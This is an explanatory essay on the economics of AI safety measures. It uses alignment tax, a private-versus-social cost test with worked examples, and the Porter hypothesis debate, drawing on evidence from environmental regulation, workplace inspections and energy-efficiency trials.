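# When commercial cost savings and AI safety measures point the same way

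## What does it mean for a safety measure to pay for itself?

An AI safety measure is anything a company does to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Testing a model before release is one, and so are filtering dangerous requests, monitoring how people use the system, and delaying a release until engineers have fixed a fault. Most of these cost something. Some also save money or bring it in, and a few return more than they cost, so that a company with no interest in anyone's safety would still adopt them. How large that group is matters for policy, since a government has little reason to order a company to do what already makes it richer. (The Porter hypothesis, the claim that well-designed strict regulation can prompt innovation that repays part or all of the cost of compliance, is a reason to doubt that companies find all such savings by themselves.)

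Two kinds of company make these decisions. Providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop AI models and sell access to them. Deployers use a provider's model in their own products or operations, such as an airline that runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, while a company that builds a model into its own AI system is a "downstream provider". Their legal duties differ, but both pay for a model and must decide how much to spend on making it safe, so "deployer" here covers both.

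### What comes back to the company

A company's private benefit from a safety measure is whatever the company itself gains. Part of it may be lower running costs. For example, a cap on the number of steps an automated agent can take limits both the damage from a runaway task and the computing bill. Part may be higher sales, if a customer such as a hospital will buy only a system that has passed certain tests. The rest is the losses the company avoids. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot answers a question about cancelling a booking with legal advice it is not qualified to give. This hurts the agency's reputation, and the agency would pay something to prevent it.

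Avoided losses are the hardest of these to argue for inside a company, because nobody sees a loss that did not happen. Cybersecurity managers have struggled with this for longer than AI companies have. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) describe how companies usually sort investments into those that generate revenue, those that save costs, and those that are compulsory. Revenue projects have a strong advantage because investors watch revenue growth, and their returns appear in the accounts. The return on a security project is the cost of the breaches it prevented, which managers can only estimate. Compulsory projects avoid this problem because skipping them carries an explicit penalty. The researchers also sent a survey to finance and technology chiefs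 at about 1,600 organisations, and found that all kinds of companies had trouble estimating future losses. Finance chiefs were less optimistic than technology chiefs that anyone could do it.

### What the company leaves out

External harm is damage that falls on people other than the company and its customers, and that the company does not pay for. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers the people in the car, and buyers who hear of it can pay less or go elsewhere. It also endangers pedestrians, who are not buying the car and so cannot put the same pressure on the company. If an injured pedestrian sues and wins, the damages become the company's own loss, and only the harm it has not paid for remains external.

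The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI. A system that lets people create intimate images of someone without their consent harms the victim psychologically and socially, but the cost of developing the product doesn't include that harm.

In cybersecurity, there is fairly direct evidence that companies leave harm to others out of their calculations. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave "little, if any, consideration" to the effects of their security spending on others, and they had no obvious motive to make themselves look worse than they were. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) warned of "rational underinvestment" for the same reason. Neither study covered AI companies, though their incentive is of the same kind.

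AI researchers use the term alignment tax, or safety tax, for the money, speed or usefulness lost by adding a safety measure to a system. The entry *Alignment Tax* on the discussion forum LessWrong describes the best case as "No Tax", where the safer system performs just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy the other one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the tax into lost performance, development costs and delay before release. Leike measures lost performance by how much extra computing would win it back. If the safer model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. The tax is negative when the measure adds value, as when safety training also makes a model better at its job.

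"Compared with the same system" is the easiest part of the definition to get wrong. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examined whether safety training reduces a model's usefulness more in some languages than in others. It measured the usefulness lost on harmless requests against the same model without safety training. Otherwise, poor performance in a language the model had never learned well could have been mistaken for an effect of safety training. Difficulty counts as well as performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats the complexity of adding a technique to existing training as part of the technique's tax, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax.

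### The adoption test

Suppose a measure costs *c*. It saves or earns the company *s*, whether or not anything ever goes wrong. It also lowers the chance of some failure by *d*, and that failure would cost the company *F* and everyone else *E*. The company gains by adopting the measure if

*s* + *dF* ≥ *c*

and the measure is worth its cost to society if

*s* + *d*(*F* + *E*) ≥ *c*.

A measure that passes the company's test is a win-win measure, because the private benefit alone covers the cost. A measure that fails the company's test but passes society's falls into the incentive gap. The two tests differ only in *dE*, the external harm that the measure is expected to prevent.

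American negligence law has used a similar comparison since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand asked, in a case about a barge that had broken loose, whether the burden of a precaution was smaller than the probability of an accident times the loss. Hand counted other people's losses, so a court that applies his formula is judging whether the precaution is worthwhile for society as a whole. An award of damages moves harm from *E* to *F*.

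Suppose a deployer can buy a monitoring system for its chatbot for $100,000. The system would save $30,000 in staff time and lower the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. A failure would cost the deployer $2 million and outsiders $10 million. The system reduces the deployer's expected loss by $20,000 (1% of $2 million), so the deployer counts $50,000 of benefit against $100,000 of cost and doesn't buy it. When outsiders' losses are included, the reduction is $120,000 (1% of $12 million). With the saved staff time, the benefit to society is $150,000, which exceeds the system's cost.

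Now suppose the same system saves $90,000 in staff time. The deployer counts $110,000 in benefits, including $20,000 in its own avoided losses, and buys the system unprompted. The danger to outsiders has not changed, and nobody at the company needs to have thought about them. In alignment tax terms, the net cost *c* − *s* has fallen from $70,000 to $10,000, which is less than the deployer's own avoided losses.

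The result also depends on *d*, which is usually the least well-known number. In the first version, with $30,000 of savings, the system is worth its cost to society if it lowers the chance of failure by at least about 0.6 percentage points, but the deployer needs a reduction of 3.5 points. The range between these two figures is the incentive gap, and an engineer might be unable to say where in it a particular monitoring system lies. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

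Some of *s* may not be a gain to society. If a safety certificate brings in customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival, the company's profit on them is the rival's loss. Suppose the whole $90,000 in the second version came from such customers, they were no better off for switching, and external harm was $5 million instead of $10 million. The company would still count $110,000 in benefits and buy the safety measure. But the benefit to society would be only the $70,000 in avoided losses, which is less than the cost. Competition can thus produce more of some kinds of safety than the benefits justify. The same correction applies to any part of *F* that comes from customers leaving for a rival after a failure.

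Tsoy finds an effect of this kind in a mathematical model of one provider and several competing deployers. Each deployer generally spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because lower accident costs help it win business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it can negotiate do not cover the full value of its safety work to deployers. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes, where most of the loss may fall on third parties.

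The test simplifies in other ways. It treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $20,000. Gordon and colleagues object that expected loss is a poor measure of risk, although their interviewees mostly used it. The test also ignores when benefits arrive. Companies discount later benefits, so at 10% a year, avoiding a $20,000 loss five years from now is worth about $12,400 today. Finally, the test assumes the company could pay *F*, which a small company facing a large claim could not.

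The largest simplification is that the company cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption, though they don't believe it, because companies are run by people, many of whom care whether their products hurt anyone. They defend it as a worst case, since motives other than profit rarely push against safety. On that assumption, they expect a company not to pay the full cost of responsible development, because it may not recoup that cost "via increased sales or the avoidance of litigation". Those two benefits are among the main entries in *s* and *dF*.

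### How much of a measure to buy

So far the company has faced a yes-or-no choice, but most safety measures can be increased by degrees: more hours of testing, more examples in the training data, a longer delay. Each addition tends to prevent less than the one before it. In Tsoy's model, accident costs shrink as a power of the amount of safety data, a pattern researchers have found in AI training generally. If that power is one half, halving the remaining avoidable costs takes four times as much data. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, a page on Hand's formula, shows the general case by plotting two curves against the level of care. The cost of precautions rises with more care, and expected accident losses fall. The best level of care is where their sum is lowest.

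A company looks for that lowest point using its own losses. In another invented case, a provider can buy rounds of adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make the model fail so that engineers can fix the problems they find. Each round costs $18,000 and halves the chance of a serious failure, which starts at 4%. As before, the failure would cost the company $2 million and outsiders $10 million.

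| Round | Chance of failure afterwards | Expected loss avoided, company only | Expected loss avoided, company and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 | 0.25% | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 | 0.125% | $2,500 | $15,000 |

The company stops after the second round, because the third would cost $18,000 and save it $10,000. For society, it would be best to stop after the fourth. The company therefore leaves a 1% chance of failure instead of 0.25%, and outsiders face an expected loss of $100,000 instead of $25,000.

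Adversarial testing is a win-win measure here. All four rounds together would pass the company's adoption test, since they cost $72,000 and would save the company $75,000. But the company buys only two, because two rounds leave it $24,000 ahead and four leave it $3,000 ahead. Someone who asked only whether the company tests its models, or whether testing pays for itself, would not learn that the company skips two of the four rounds.

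## If safety saves money, why would a company need to be told?

The adoption test assumes that a company knows what a measure will cost and save, and acts on that knowledge. If this were always true, no government would need to require a win-win measure, because every company would already have adopted it. Economists often illustrate this reasoning with a $10 bill that nobody finds on the ground because somebody else would already have picked it up.

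Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought companies were missing plenty of chances to save money. He first argued this in a short magazine essay in 1991, and Porter and van der Linde (1995) made the full case in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They held that well-designed environmental standards can prompt innovation that "may partially or more than fully offset the costs of complying", and they called these savings innovation offsets. They wrote only about the cost to companies, which they thought was far higher than it needed to be, and left aside whether cleaner air and water were worth paying for.

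### Where the unclaimed savings come from

The argument about the $10 bill works if technology doesn't change and companies already know all their options. Porter and van der Linde replied that companies have more possible improvements than time to look into them. One large chemical producer believed it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497.

Their clearest evidence of missed savings is Green Lights, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Companies that joined promised to review all their uses of electricity, and the agency advised them on efficient lighting, heating and cooling. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects they reported repaid their cost within two years, a return of at least 50% a year for as long as the equipment lasts. Yet the companies carried out these projects only after joining. This is better evidence that companies miss good investments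 than that they need a law to find them, because advice and some cajoling were enough for these companies. The companies that volunteered may also have had more to gain than those that stayed out.

Porter and van der Linde argue that cutting pollution saves money because pollution is mostly waste. The company has bought a material, failed to use all of it, and must then pay to store and dispose of the rest. The savings from fixing this can come from the product or from the way the company makes it.

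A product offset is a better or cheaper product. Raytheon, an electronics and defence company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this impossible, but they eventually found a reusable cleaning agent that cost less to run and raised the average quality of the boards. Hitachi redesigned its appliances so that recyclers could take them apart faster, as a 1991 Japanese law encouraged. Its washing machines ended up with 16% fewer parts and its vacuum cleaners with 30% fewer, which made them easier to assemble.

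A process offset is a cheaper way of making the same thing. When regulators required Dow Chemical to close some ponds where it evaporated wastewater, Dow rearranged the steps of its process so that it no longer needed the ponds. The new process used less caustic soda and let Dow reuse part of the waste elsewhere in the plant. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for violating its discharge permits. It installed a system that purified and reused the water from its plating baths, and its water use fell from 500,000 gallons a week to 500. The purified water was 40 times cleaner than city water, which also improved the plating. A 3M plant switched from a solvent to water for coating tablets.

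| Company | Spent | Saved each year | Time to repay | Cost of ordinary pollution-control equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | $250,000 | $2.4 million | about 5 weeks | not given |
| Robbins | $220,000 | over $115,000 | just under 2 years | about $500,000 |
| 3M (tablets) | $60,000 | $15,000 | 4 years | $180,000 |

The last column is easy to misread as profit, but a company saves the price of a treatment plant only if the law would otherwise make it buy one. The Robbins system was profitable with or without a rule, since $115,000 a year repays $220,000 in under two years. The 3M project is less clear. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the new coating process would have to run for more than five years before the solvent savings covered the investment. With the rule in force, the process was clearly the cheapest way to comply, but complying did not necessarily make 3M richer.

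### What a rule adds

Porter and van der Linde list six purposes that a good rule can serve. First, it shows managers where waste is likely. Second, it makes companies collect information, which can be enough by itself to reduce pollution. US law requires more than 20,000 factories to publish their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals, and many cut those releases although the reporting rule does not require it. Third, it makes the return on a clean investment more certain. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* makes a related argument about AI, that unclear rules hold companies back more than rules themselves do. Fourth, it puts pressure on an organisation to change, much as a strong competitor does. Fifth, while cleaner methods are still new and expensive, it stops rivals from gaining ground by avoiding them. Sixth, it secures the cleaner result where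 the savings do not cover the cost. This last purpose is the ordinary case for regulating. It does not depend on companies having overlooked savings, and it applies to any measure in the incentive gap.

They also claimed that a strict rule can cost a company less overall than a lax one. A company can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter to the end of the pipe, which saves it nothing. A filter may not be enough to meet a strict rule, so engineers have to redesign the process, which can save money. For example, a filter might cost $1 million, while a redesign costs $3 million but saves $2.5 million, for a net cost of $500,000.

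However, the company could have chosen the redesign under the lax rule. Any design that satisfies the strict rule normally satisfies the lax one, so a company that had compared all its options would never be better off under the strict rule. The claim holds only if companies don't compare their options properly until a rule forces them to.

Porter and van der Linde thought a strict rule also had to be well designed. They wanted regulators to set the result and leave the method to industry, encourage improvement beyond the standard, and keep the rules predictable. They thought most US environmental law failed on these counts because it steered companies towards particular technologies. Wagner (2003), reviewing the debate in *The Porter Hypothesis Revisited*, reports that critics doubted whether existing regulators could write rules both strict and efficient, and finds some merit in this. Requiring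 good design also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can always answer that an expensive rule was badly designed.

### What hand-picked cases can show

One good example refutes the claim that companies never miss a chance to save money, and Dow's five-week payback looks like one. The cases also show how offsets come about, which helps anyone looking for them in another industry. But Porter and van der Linde chose cases that went well, so the cases can't show how often a rule pays for itself. They conceded in a footnote that no number of examples proves that companies can always innovate, and added that nobody had collected cases that showed the opposite.

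Their broadest evidence came from INFORM, an environmental research group that studied 181 waste-prevention projects at 29 chemical plants. Only one raised costs on balance. For the 27 projects where INFORM could calculate the return, each dollar spent saved an average of $3.49 a year. These figures cover only projects that the plants had decided to carry out. They would exclude ideas that managers had rejected as too expensive, as well as the filters and treatment plants that Porter and van der Linde themselves regarded as inherently costly. The chemical plants cited waste disposal costs more often than regulation as their reason for the projects.

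A project can also save money in a business that is unprofitable overall. Changes at a dye plant in New Jersey saved its owner, Ciba-Geigy, $740,000 a year, but the plant later closed.

Some companies can profit from complying with a rule even when the rule costs companies money overall, because returns to research are very uneven. A few projects pay off hugely and most do not. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), a review of two decades of research, takes this argument from the economist David Popp. If ten companies each spend $100,000 to comply with a rule, and one discovers a saving worth $600,000 while the other nine discover nothing, together they have spent $1 million to save $600,000. A case study of the one successful company would still show a net gain of $500,000.

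### Three versions of the hypothesis

People who argue about the Porter hypothesis are often arguing about different claims. Jaffe and Palmer separated three of them in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997).

The weak version is that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. A company that must cut its emissions will look for cheaper ways to do it. This doesn't imply that the company ends up better off, and Jaffe and Palmer thought that, on the usual assumptions about profit, it must end up worse off.

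The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis is that regulations stimulate innovation if they set outcomes and let companies choose how to meet them. Jaffe and Palmer pointed out that almost no existing US environmental rules worked this way, so it was unclear whether the narrow version applied to them.

The strong version is that companies do not normally find or pursue every profitable opportunity, and that the shock of a new rule may lead them to products or processes that both comply and raise profits. Only this version implies that companies have failed to adopt some win-win measures.

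Later papers define these versions differently. Ambec and colleagues apply the weak version to "properly designed" regulation, a condition that Jaffe and Palmer attached only to the narrow version. *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, a later test of all three versions, defines the narrow one as the claim that flexible policies give companies more incentive to innovate than prescriptive policies do. Readers who see a statement that research supports the weak version should therefore check which claim the researchers tested. After twenty years of statistical tests, Ambec and colleagues still found the evidence on the hypothesis conflicting.

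Two papers from 2025 apply the hypothesis to AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) states it in its strong form, that innovation "more than offsets compliance costs", and treats it as showing that regulation need not sacrifice innovation. Porter and van der Linde made a weaker claim, that full offsets were possible and often likely but not assured. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the hypothesis to argue for early compliance with the EU's AI Act. It cites data protection law as a precedent, describing it as disruptive and costly at first but later good for companies' computer systems and risk management.

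Some harm from AI is a sign of waste, as pollution can be. If a chatbot invents an answer and an employee has to correct it, the company has paid for both the computing and the employee's time, and preventing the error saves both. But when a user requests an intimate image made without the subject's consent, the company wastes nothing by supplying it, because the user gets what they wanted, and it may lose a customer by refusing.

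### The economists' reply

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied to Porter and van der Linde in the same journal issue. They argue on theoretical grounds that a constraint cannot raise the profit of a company that is already choosing well. A rule removes options, so the company's profit falls if its best option is removed and otherwise stays the same.

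Innovation does not change this. Suppose a factory earns $10 million a year with a dirty process and would earn $9 million with a clean one. A rule banning the dirty process would reduce its profits by $1 million a year and give it a reason to improve the clean one. Suppose it does so and, after paying for the research, earns $9.6 million a year. The rule has prompted innovation, as the weak version predicts. But the innovation has repaid only 60% of the cost of compliance, so the factory is still $400,000 a year worse off, which contradicts the strong version. If the factory had expected the research to lift profits above $10 million, it would have done it before anyone passed a rule.

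According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, which summarised both papers, Palmer and colleagues cited government estimates that the United States spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992 and that offsets came to less than $2 billion. As for the case studies, they remarked that with hundreds of thousands of companies under regulation "it would be hard not to find instances" of a gain. They contacted Dow and three other companies from Porter and van der Linde's examples, and an official at each said that environmental regulation was a significant net cost to the company. This does not contradict the case studies, since Dow could save $2.4 million a year on one process and spend far more on others.

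Porter and van der Linde distrusted such figures. Companies report their own compliance costs, and it is easier to record the price of a filter than the value of a better product. Jaffe and Palmer agreed that published output figures would probably omit much of the benefit from a redesigned process. So the true offsets in 1992 may well have exceeded $2 billion. But they would have had to be more than fifty times that estimate to cover the whole bill, and it is hard to believe that the accounts omitted that much.

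The case is stronger against forecasts made before a rule takes effect, because they often assume no innovation and come from industries that oppose the rule. In one study of pulp and paper mills, the industry had predicted a cost of $16.40 a ton, and the actual cost was between $4.00 and $5.50. Regulators should therefore be sceptical of industry estimates of what a proposed rule will cost. But the mills still paid at least $4.00 a ton, so the example supports only the claim that savings can offset part of a rule's cost.

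The two sides also disagreed about what else the engineers might have been doing. *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?*, an article by the free-market writers Shaw and Stroup, reports Palmer and colleagues' point that a company concentrating on environmental innovation gives up other opportunities. A team that saves $1 million a year by cutting waste has cost the company money if it would have saved $2 million a year on something else. Porter and van der Linde answered that companies had paid so little attention to environmental improvements that the easy ones were probably still available. That may have been right in 1995, but it becomes less true as companies make those improvements.

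Palmer and colleagues concluded that a pollution rule's benefits to society have to justify its cost, not that governments should stop regulating pollution. This is the adoption test applied to society as a whole. A rule can easily pass it and still make every company it covers poorer. They worried that a promise of free regulation would lead people to skip comparing costs with benefits.

### When the reply fails

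The reply is logically valid, so any mistake must be in its two premises. The first is that the company picks its most profitable option. The second is that a rule changes only which options the company has, leaving prices and rivals' behaviour as they were. Ambec and colleagues collect the theories in which one of these premises is false.

Managers choose on a company's behalf, and what suits them may not suit the company. A manager may dislike risk, have no time to study the options, or put things off. A new process costs money and disrupts work this year, while the savings come later, perhaps under a successor. A manager who gives too much weight to the present will postpone the change every year, even if it would pay for itself several times over. A legal deadline ends the postponement, much as compulsion helps the security projects that Gordon and colleagues described.

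Managers can also mislead their own employers. Suppose a cleaner process would cost $1 million and be worth $1.2 million to the company. The plant manager, who alone knows the true cost, asks for $1.5 million, hoping to keep the difference as spare money in the budget. Head office can't check the figure and rejects the project. In a model by Ambec and Philippe Barla, regulation reduces what managers can extract by exaggerating costs. The company gains overall if that reduction is larger than the cost of complying.

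Shaw and Stroup doubt that much of this slack survives in a competitive economy. They compare the Porter hypothesis to an older theory that unions, by forcing wages up, would shock managers into finding equal savings. But studies in the United States and Britain found that unionised companies had lower profits. The comparison is a good reason not to expect such shocks to pay for themselves in general, but it doesn't explain why the companies in Green Lights had passed up investments that paid back in two years.

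A company may have good reason to skip a worthwhile safety measure if buyers can't tell which products are safer. Suppose making a medical chatbot safer costs $10,000 per customer. Hospitals would pay $30,000 more for a safer one if they could recognise it, but they can't, because every seller claims to be safe. A provider that spends the $10,000 gets the same price as one that doesn't, so none of them spends it, even though a price increase between $10,000 and $30,000 would leave both sellers and hospitals better off. Environmental economists describe the same outcome for clean products, where fierce competition leaves only dirty ones on the market. A trustworthy label can fix this by letting the better seller charge more. A minimum standard for every seller can also fix it, if buyers know the standard exists and believe that someone enforces it.

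A company may decline to fund research that would save money if its rivals can copy the results. Suppose five providers could each spend $1 million on research into cheaper ways of testing models, and the results of each project would save every provider $400,000. A provider that goes ahead alone spends $1 million to save $400,000, so each is right to refuse. If a rule makes all five do the research, each spends $1 million and saves $2 million, leaving it $1 million better off. The economist Robert Mohr built a similar model for clean technology, in which a rule that forces adoption can move a whole industry from low to high investment in research and leave every company in it better off.

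Copying and invisible quality are problems for the reply because neither depends on companies being foolish. Palmer and colleagues' argument covers one company facing a new constraint while everything around it stays the same. A rule that binds a whole industry also changes what rivals do and what buyers can count on, so it can raise the profit of a company that had made no mistake.

A company can also profit from a rule without an innovation offset. If a rule makes it harder for new companies to enter a market, or cuts the industry's output, prices rise and the established companies earn more without having improved anything. Shaw and Stroup mention the logging limits that protected the northern spotted owl. The limits drastically reduced logging in public forests and raised timber prices, which helped Weyerhaeuser, which cut trees mainly on its own land, at its customers' expense. An AI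 provider that welcomes strict licensing might have found a cheaper way to be safe, or it might expect the licence to keep competitors out, and we couldn't tell which from its profits alone.

How much a regulator has to know also depends on why the company hasn't taken a measure. Ambec and colleagues ask whether regulators are better placed than managers to spot profitable opportunities, and usually they are not. But they don't need to be for a reporting rule, which only makes the company look at its own figures, or for a label, which only requires someone to check a claim. To order a particular measure because it will save the company money, a regulator must know the company's costs better than its managers do.

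## Has safety regulation paid for itself in other industries?

In theory, a rule can raise a company's profit. Most measurements of how often this happens concern environmental regulation, where the Porter hypothesis began. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) pooled 103 publications that estimated how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. Of the more than 2,000 estimates, some showed gains and others losses. The most likely result was statistically insignificant, meaning the data could not distinguish the effect from zero.

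Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole states, regions or countries than in studies of factories, companies or industries. Cohen and Tubb see this as consistent with the strong version of the hypothesis, in which rules lead to innovation that eventually makes a country more competitive. But a country can gain while the regulated companies lose. For example, a limit on smoke might cost power stations money but bring orders to companies that make filters. To judge whether a company would adopt a measure for its own benefit, we need the company-level estimates, which are less favourable.

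The statistically insignificant results also count against the opposite view, that environmental rules routinely do severe harm to the companies they cover, because large losses would have been easy to detect.

### Innovation without profit

The evidence is much better for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation stimulates some kinds of innovation. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. They describe this as confirming the hypothesis overall, but more innovation does not necessarily mean more profit.

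*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites Zhang and colleagues as support for the strong version, although their meta-analysis measured innovation, not profit.

Newer reviews find the same difference between innovation and profit. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviews the 84 most cited papers on the subject from 2016 to 2022. Researchers tested and confirmed the weak version most often, and rejected the strong and narrow versions far more often than the weak one. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis* covers 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025 and reports consistent support for the weak and narrow versions, while results for the strong version depend on context.

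The two reviews disagree about the narrow version, which holds that rules work better when companies can choose how to comply. Zhang and colleagues say their findings support it, but they found that command-and-control rules, which impose set standards, had the strongest and most consistent effect on green innovation. Porter and van der Linde thought such rules were the least likely to work. The findings may conflict partly because researchers measure different things. Lah and Kotnik found no common indicators for innovation, productivity or environmental performance.

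### Which companies gain

Results can differ widely between companies even when the average is near zero. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* compares changes in the strictness of environmental policy with later productivity growth. It covers industries in 17 countries from 1990 to 2009 and individual companies in 11 countries from 2000 to 2009, with over a million company observations.

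After policy became stricter, productivity rose in the most productive fifth of companies and fell in the least productive half. But no industry's overall productivity growth fell, and it rose for a while in the most technologically advanced industries. The researchers think this happened because some of the weakest companies closed and production moved to better ones. In the part of the data where they could check this, companies further behind the leaders were less likely to survive.

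Closures can raise an industry's productivity without making any company in it more productive. Suppose an industry has four factories of equal size that produce $100,000, $90,000, $80,000 and $50,000 of goods per worker each year, an average of $80,000. A new rule costs every factory $2,000 per worker each year, and the weakest one closes. After that cost, the other three average $88,000, so the industry's productivity has risen by 10%, although each surviving factory is less productive than before.

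The OECD researchers did find gains among the leading companies, which may have had more money and skill to adapt. So when a leading company says a strict rule would be good for business, that may be true for the company but not for most of its competitors.

Taxes and other market-based policies did less harm to productivity than fixed standards, which fits the narrow version. In *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, Mansouri and Tounsi (2026) studied 48 countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. To separate the effect of taxes from other differences between countries, they used past carbon emissions to predict each country's taxes. This works only if past emissions affect productivity through taxes alone, which is a strong assumption because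 emissions also rise and fall with industrial output.

### Workplace inspections and undetected costs

Countries with strict environmental rules differ from other countries in many ways, and statistical adjustments may not account for all of them. Research on workplace safety has an advantage because American inspectors have chosen some workplaces at random.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied California companies in industries with high injury rates. Inspectors had picked companies at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list of candidates, so they matched each of 409 inspected companies with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, published under the same title, therefore classifies it as non-experimental and rates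 its causal evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate. This time they had the results of the lottery that selected which of 13,251 workplaces to inspect. In the year of the inspection and the next three, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Only about 80% of them were inspected, so inspections reduced these injuries by about 4% where they took place.

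| | California | Federal programme |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 409 inspected, 409 matched | 13,251 in a lottery |
| Period | 1996–2006 | 2001–2010 |
| Fall in injuries after inspection | 9.4% | 4% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval: 2.1% to 17.7% | p = 0.07 |
| Fall in injury costs | 26% | not given |
| Effect on sales, jobs and survival | none detected | none detected |

The p-value of 0.07 means that if inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the federal study, calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The 4% may understate the effect, because 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery had an inspection within the following three years anyway. The two studies are consistent, since 4% lies inside the California study's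 interval. But the federal study is larger and uses a true lottery, so 4% is the safer estimate for a similar programme.

The California study does not show whether the inspections saved employers money overall. The 26% fall in injury costs covers only workers' compensation claims, which are part of the avoided loss in the adoption test. The study did not measure the cost *c*, which includes what employers spent on machine guards, training and lost working time.

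The business results can't show whether safety regulation paid for itself. Suppose a factory with $10 million in sales earns a profit of $500,000, and new safety equipment costs it $100,000 a year. Its profit falls by a fifth, but its sales, workforce and credit rating might all stay the same. The extra cost is only 1% of sales, and a factory's sales can easily change by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. A study that finds no detectable cost shows only that any harm was too small or too well hidden for its measures to detect, and it could have missed a small gain for the same reason.

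Neither inspection study showed that inspections save companies money overall, because neither compared the costs and benefits to the same company. The studies do give employers' groups a good reason to stop predicting job losses from inspections, and they make it plausible that inspections are worthwhile for society. A federal inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury, excluding employers' spending.

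The studies also compared inspected workplaces with others that had the same legal duties. They therefore measured the effect of inspections and don't show whether the safety rules themselves were cheap.

### Forecast savings and measured savings

Savings that people seem to be missing may not exist. Engineers have long calculated that insulation and better heating would save households more than they cost, and economists have tried to explain why so few people buy them. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested these calculations with a randomised trial of about 30,000 households in Michigan.

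The US government's Weatherization Assistance Program offered these households free improvements, such as new furnaces and insulation. It paid only for improvements that an engineering model predicted would repay their cost. The researchers couldn't force anyone to accept, so they randomly selected about a quarter of the households and encouraged them to apply. This took almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls. About 6% of the encouraged households participated, compared with under 1% of the rest.

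Fowlie and colleagues randomly chose which households to encourage to join, so they compared everyone in the encouraged group with everyone outside it, then adjusted for the small number who had joined. If energy use fell by 1% across the encouraged group, and an extra 5% of its households had joined because of the encouragement, those households must have cut their use by about 20% on average. The study found roughly this.

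A 20% cut was far less than the model had predicted. For the households that joined because of the encouragement, the improvements cost an average of $4,585, and the model predicted that they would save $9,810 over the improvements' lifetime. The measured savings were worth $2,349, about half the cost. Savings covered only 76% of the cost even under the most favourable assumptions about how long the improvements last and how to discount later savings.

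Surveyors for the study found no significant difference in indoor temperature, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that people had used the cheaper heating to keep their homes warmer. If the households had paid for the work themselves, their return would have been about −2.3% a year. The return to society was worse, at −7.8%, even with the benefits of lower emissions included. Part of what each household saved on its bill was a cost shifted to other energy customers.

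The trial tested a subsidy for households, not a rule for companies, but it is still a reason for caution about any safety measure whose savings come from a forecast. A shortfall matters less when the forecast savings are large relative to the cost. In Michigan, the forecast savings were about $2.14 for each dollar spent, so the investment would lose money if the real savings fell below 47% of the forecast, and they came to only 24%. The lighting projects that Porter and van der Linde described had more room for error. If a project with a forecast payback of two years delivered only 24% of its forecast savings, it would repay its cost in a little over eight years. That could still be a good investment if the equipment lasted for twenty.

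Forecasts can also be too low. Google began writing parts of its Android operating system in the programming language Rust for security reasons. In the older languages C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let software read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers use such mistakes to take control of devices. Rust checks for most of these mistakes before the software runs. Android had 223 of these memory flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

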